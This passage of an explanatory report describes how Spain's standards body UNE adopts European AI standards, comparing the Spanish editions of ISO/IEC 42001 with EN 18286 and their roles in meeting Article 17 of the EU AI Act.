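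UNE must also withdraw any Spanish standard that conflicts with the new one. The foreword of each European standard states the deadlines, usually six months after the text becomes available. The withdrawal deadline can be later, particularly for electrical products, because manufacturers need time to change their designs.

The rule applies whether or not Spain has any use for the standard. BOE's *Resolución de 31 de agosto de 2026* (2026), which lists the standards UNE adopted that month, includes one containing Slovakia's national rules for overhead power lines. The benefit of the rule is that a company can sell in 34 countries on the basis of one text.

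The duty also limits what Spain can achieve with national specifications, such as those on the energy efficiency of AI. If JTC 21 later writes a European standard on the same subject, UNE will have to withdraw any national specification that conflicts with it. Only the parts of the Spanish work that the committee had used would then survive.

### Ratification or a Spanish text

UNE can adopt a European standard by ratifying it or by publishing a Spanish translation. Ratification gives the standard a Spanish title and code but usually leaves the contents in English. A translation has the same status as the official English, French and German versions once UNE has notified CEN and CENELEC of it, so a company can rely on the Spanish wording.

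The industry ministry publishes a separate monthly list in the BOE for each route. The ratification list gives each standard's Spanish title, its European code, the date it became available and any older standards it annuls. The list of approved standards covers the texts UNE has published itself, including purely Spanish ones (for July, BOE's *Resolución de 2 de agosto de 2026*). Two further lists cover drafts (BOE's *Resolución de 31 de agosto de 2026*) and annulled standards (BOE's *Resolución de 1 de junio de 2026*). The BOE does not print the standards themselves, which are sold separately.

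UNE ratifies documents much faster than it publishes them. Nearly all the documents it ratified in August 2026 had become available between late June and mid-July, while many of the texts it published in July came from international standards dated 2025.

Ratification can leave Spanish users without a Spanish text they had before. In July, UNE ratified a new standard on how easily fabrics catch fire, which annulled a 2004 edition, according to the ratification list in BOE's *Resolución de 2 de agosto de 2026* (2026). The 2004 edition presumably had a Spanish text, because the ministry normally marks ratified standards and that edition has no mark. A laboratory in Spain that tests curtains may now have to work from the English text of the new standard.

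UNE can ratify an AI document without publishing it in Spanish, as it did with the bias report CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24027. ISO and IEC published the report in 2021, the European edition is dated 2023, and UNE ratified it in February 2024. The catalogue entry has a Spanish title but offers the text only in English (UNE, 2024). A Madrid charity that works on hiring discrimination could find the report by searching for "sesgos" (biases) and then be unable to read it. UNE had less reason to pay for a translation because the document is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. In August 2026 UNE also ratified a guide to machine learning in medical devices.

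### The Spanish editions of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. Spain has adopted it as a national standard twice.

| Edition | Date | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | December 2023 | The international standard |
| UNE-ISO/IEC 42001:2025 | 23 April 2025 | Spain's own adoption, in Spanish |
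| EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | Early 2026 | The European adoption by JTC 21 |
| UNE-EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | 8 April 2026 | Spain's adoption of the European standard, in Spanish and English |

Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 was voluntary, because no country has to adopt an ISO standard. UNE translated it and released the Spanish edition about 16 months after the international text (UNE, 2025). In its announcement, UNE noted that an independent body can certify companies against the standard, and that experts from the Spanish subcommittee had helped write the international text.

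The second adoption was compulsory because JTC 21 had made the text a European standard. The month of the European adoption is uncertain, but the ministry took comments on a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 until 8 January 2026, and UNE published its new edition on 8 April. CEN's catalogue entry, *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), lists British, Dutch, Irish, Swedish and Spanish editions but gives no reason for the European adoption. The most likely reason is uniformity, because every member must now offer the same text and withdraw anything that conflicts with it. The adoption cannot have been meant as a route to compliance with Article 17, because the Commission had ruled that out in 2025.

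The requirements did not change between the first and second Spanish editions. UNE describes both as identical to the international standard of 2023, the first in an extract (UNE, 2025) and the second in its catalogue (UNE, 2026). The Spanish text grew from 70 pages to 72 (UNE, 2026), probably to make room for a European foreword.

A company that AENOR or a competitor certified against the 2025 edition should therefore not need a new audit just because of the new prefix. At most, the certifier might update the standard's code on the certificate at the next renewal. A new international edition with different requirements could require a new audit.

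### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity

EN ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are both European standards from JTC 21 on how an organisation manages AI, but the Commission has cited only EN 18286. The new "EN" prefix on ISO/IEC 42001 could easily mislead people, because many European standards have no role in EU law and the prefix alone carries no presumption of conformity. A company with a 42001 certificate still has to show separately that it meets Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management.

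The main reason is that the two standards serve different parties' objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use, develop or provide AI responsibly while pursuing its own objectives, and compliance with the law is one aim among several. The organisation writes its own AI policy, sets its own targets and can match its controls to the risks it finds, so the standard is flexible enough for both a hospital that only buys AI and a company that builds it.

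EN 18286 is for providers and starts from the product. The October 2025 draft defines quality as a set of characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, in which quality also includes customers' expectations.

The Seville recruitment company, for example, sells to employers, who may be pleased with software that ranks a thousand applicants in a minute. Their satisfaction would count as quality under ISO 9001. Under EN 18286, it would not make up for unlawful discrimination against older applicants, even though the applicants are not customers and may not know the software exists.

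The two standards also treat risk differently. In ISO/IEC 42001, as in other ISO management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad, so the company plans for "risks and opportunities". The draft of EN 18286 follows the Act's definition, which concerns only harm, and counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. To judge how severe such interference is, a provider must consider how many people it affects, whether they include children, and whether it can be put right. Losing a large client could be a serious risk under ISO/IEC 42001, but it is not the kind of harm EN 18286 is meant to protect people from.

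### How much of Article 17 each standard covers

Article 17 lists thirteen elements of a quality management system. The table matches them with the closest clauses in each standard, based on clause titles, and combines the two elements on design and development. The clause numbers for EN 18286 come from the draft and may differ in the final text.

| Element of Article 17 | Draft EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
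|---|---|---|
| Strategy for regulatory compliance | 4.4 | No separate clause |
| Design and development (two elements) | 8.3 | Controls in the annexes |
| Testing and validation | 8.4 | Controls in the annexes |
| Technical specifications and standards | 4.4.3 | No separate clause |
| Data management | 8.5 | Controls in the annexes |
| Risk management | 8.1 | 6.1, 8.2 and 8.3 |
| Monitoring after sale | 9.4 | No separate clause |
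| Reporting serious incidents | 9.5 | No separate clause |
| Communication with authorities and others | 7.3 | 7.4, on communication in general |
| Records and documentation | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Resources and supply | 7.1 and 9.2 | 7.1 and controls in the annexes |
| Responsibilities of staff and management | 5.3 | 5.3 |

ISO/IEC 42001 covers what any well-run organisation needs, such as clear responsibilities and good records, better than it covers duties that exist only because of the Act. Even where the two standards have clauses on the same subject, those clauses can match only loosely. For example, a company could carry out the risk assessment in 42001 thoroughly but concentrate on risks to its own reputation.

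Annex ZA of EN 18286 determines how far the presumption of conformity extends. The announcements by CEN-CENELEC and BSI, the British standards body (*EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026), both link the standard to Article 17. The draft also has clauses on monitoring after sale and on serious incidents, which the Act regulates in more detail in Articles 72 and 73. A provider should check the annex before assuming that the presumption also covers those articles.

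It does not extend to the requirements for the AI system itself, in Articles 9 to 15. The draft instead tells providers to choose a way to meet each of these and document it. They may use:

- harmonised standards that the Commission has cited
- common specifications
- other standards
- other technical solutions, including ones they develop themselves

The first two options are currently unavailable because the Commission has cited no standard for those articles and, as of February 2026, planned no common specifications. A company that applies EN 18286 in full therefore still has to show in its own way that its software is accurate enough or keeps adequate logs.

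### What a certified company can reuse

If the Seville company already has a 42001 certificate, it can keep much of its general management, including assigned responsibilities, staff training, document control and procedures for correcting mistakes. The draft of EN 18286 encourages providers to build its requirements into their existing processes and does not require a separate quality management system. Annex D of the draft shows which clauses of the two standards correspond, since they are arranged differently.

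The company should first check what its certificate covers. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets the scope of its own management system, so the company's system might cover its internal use of AI but not the recruitment software. Under EN 18286, the scope starts from the AI systems the provider wants to cover.

It would then have to add several things:

- **A compliance strategy.** The company identifies every legal requirement that applies to the software and records how it meets each one.
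- **Checks on fundamental rights.** The draft suggests several methods, such as consulting applicants or groups that represent them, testing the software in real conditions, or asking independent experts to review it.
- **Monitoring after sale.** The company follows how the software performs at its customers' offices and reports serious incidents. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a case of unlawful discrimination could count even if nobody was physically hurt.
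- **Control of changes.** Before each update, the company works out whether it is a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects the software's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

The draft also has a clause on environmental sustainability. If UNE's energy specifications become widely used, this clause is one place where a Spanish provider might apply them.

A 42001 certificate probably saves the company a lot of organisational work and paperwork, but much less work on the software. The software work is also harder to hire a consultant for, because it requires people who know how the product behaves.

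For organisations that only use AI, or whose products are not high-risk, EN 18286 is mostly unnecessary and 42001 remains the more natural choice.

### Whether UNE-EN 18286 exists

As of December 2026, no confirmed record of a UNE-EN 18286 exists. The standard is not on the ratification lists for July and August, or on July's list of approved standards.

Its absence from the August list proves little, because the newest document on that list became available on 17 July. BSI announced the publication of EN 18286 on 24 July, and the iTeh Standards catalogue dates it to 4 August, so the September list is the first where it would naturally appear. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), Ingenieros.es' report on the standard's citation in October, used the European code, but a Spanish journalist might well have done so even if UNE had already adopted the standard.

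Estonia's standards body, EVS, was already presenting EN 18286 under its national code on 21 August, in *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026). But Spain's UNE is probably not late, because it has until January or February 2027 to adopt the standard if the usual six months apply.

UNE will most likely ratify EN 18286 first and offer it in English. It did this in July 2026 with six standards on digital product passports, which also support EU legislation and had become available on 27 May. UNE was able to publish the European edition of 42001 in Spanish quickly because it had translated the same text a year earlier. EN 18286, by contrast, is a new text, and its draft has more than 50 pages.

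A Spanish edition of EN 18286 would help companies connect its terms to those in the official Spanish text of the AI Act, the source of many of its definitions. The English "deployer", for instance, is "responsable del despliegue" in the Spanish Act. A company working from an English standard has to match such terms itself, and a mistake could lead it to assign a legal duty to the wrong party.

None of this delays the standard's legal effect in Spain. The Commission cited EN 18286 itself, not its national editions, so Spanish providers have been able to rely on the presumption of conformity since October 2026. The Seville company could buy another country's edition today, as the requirements are the same. For guidance in Spanish, it can read AESIA's *Guía del sistema de gestión de la calidad* (2025) alongside that edition.
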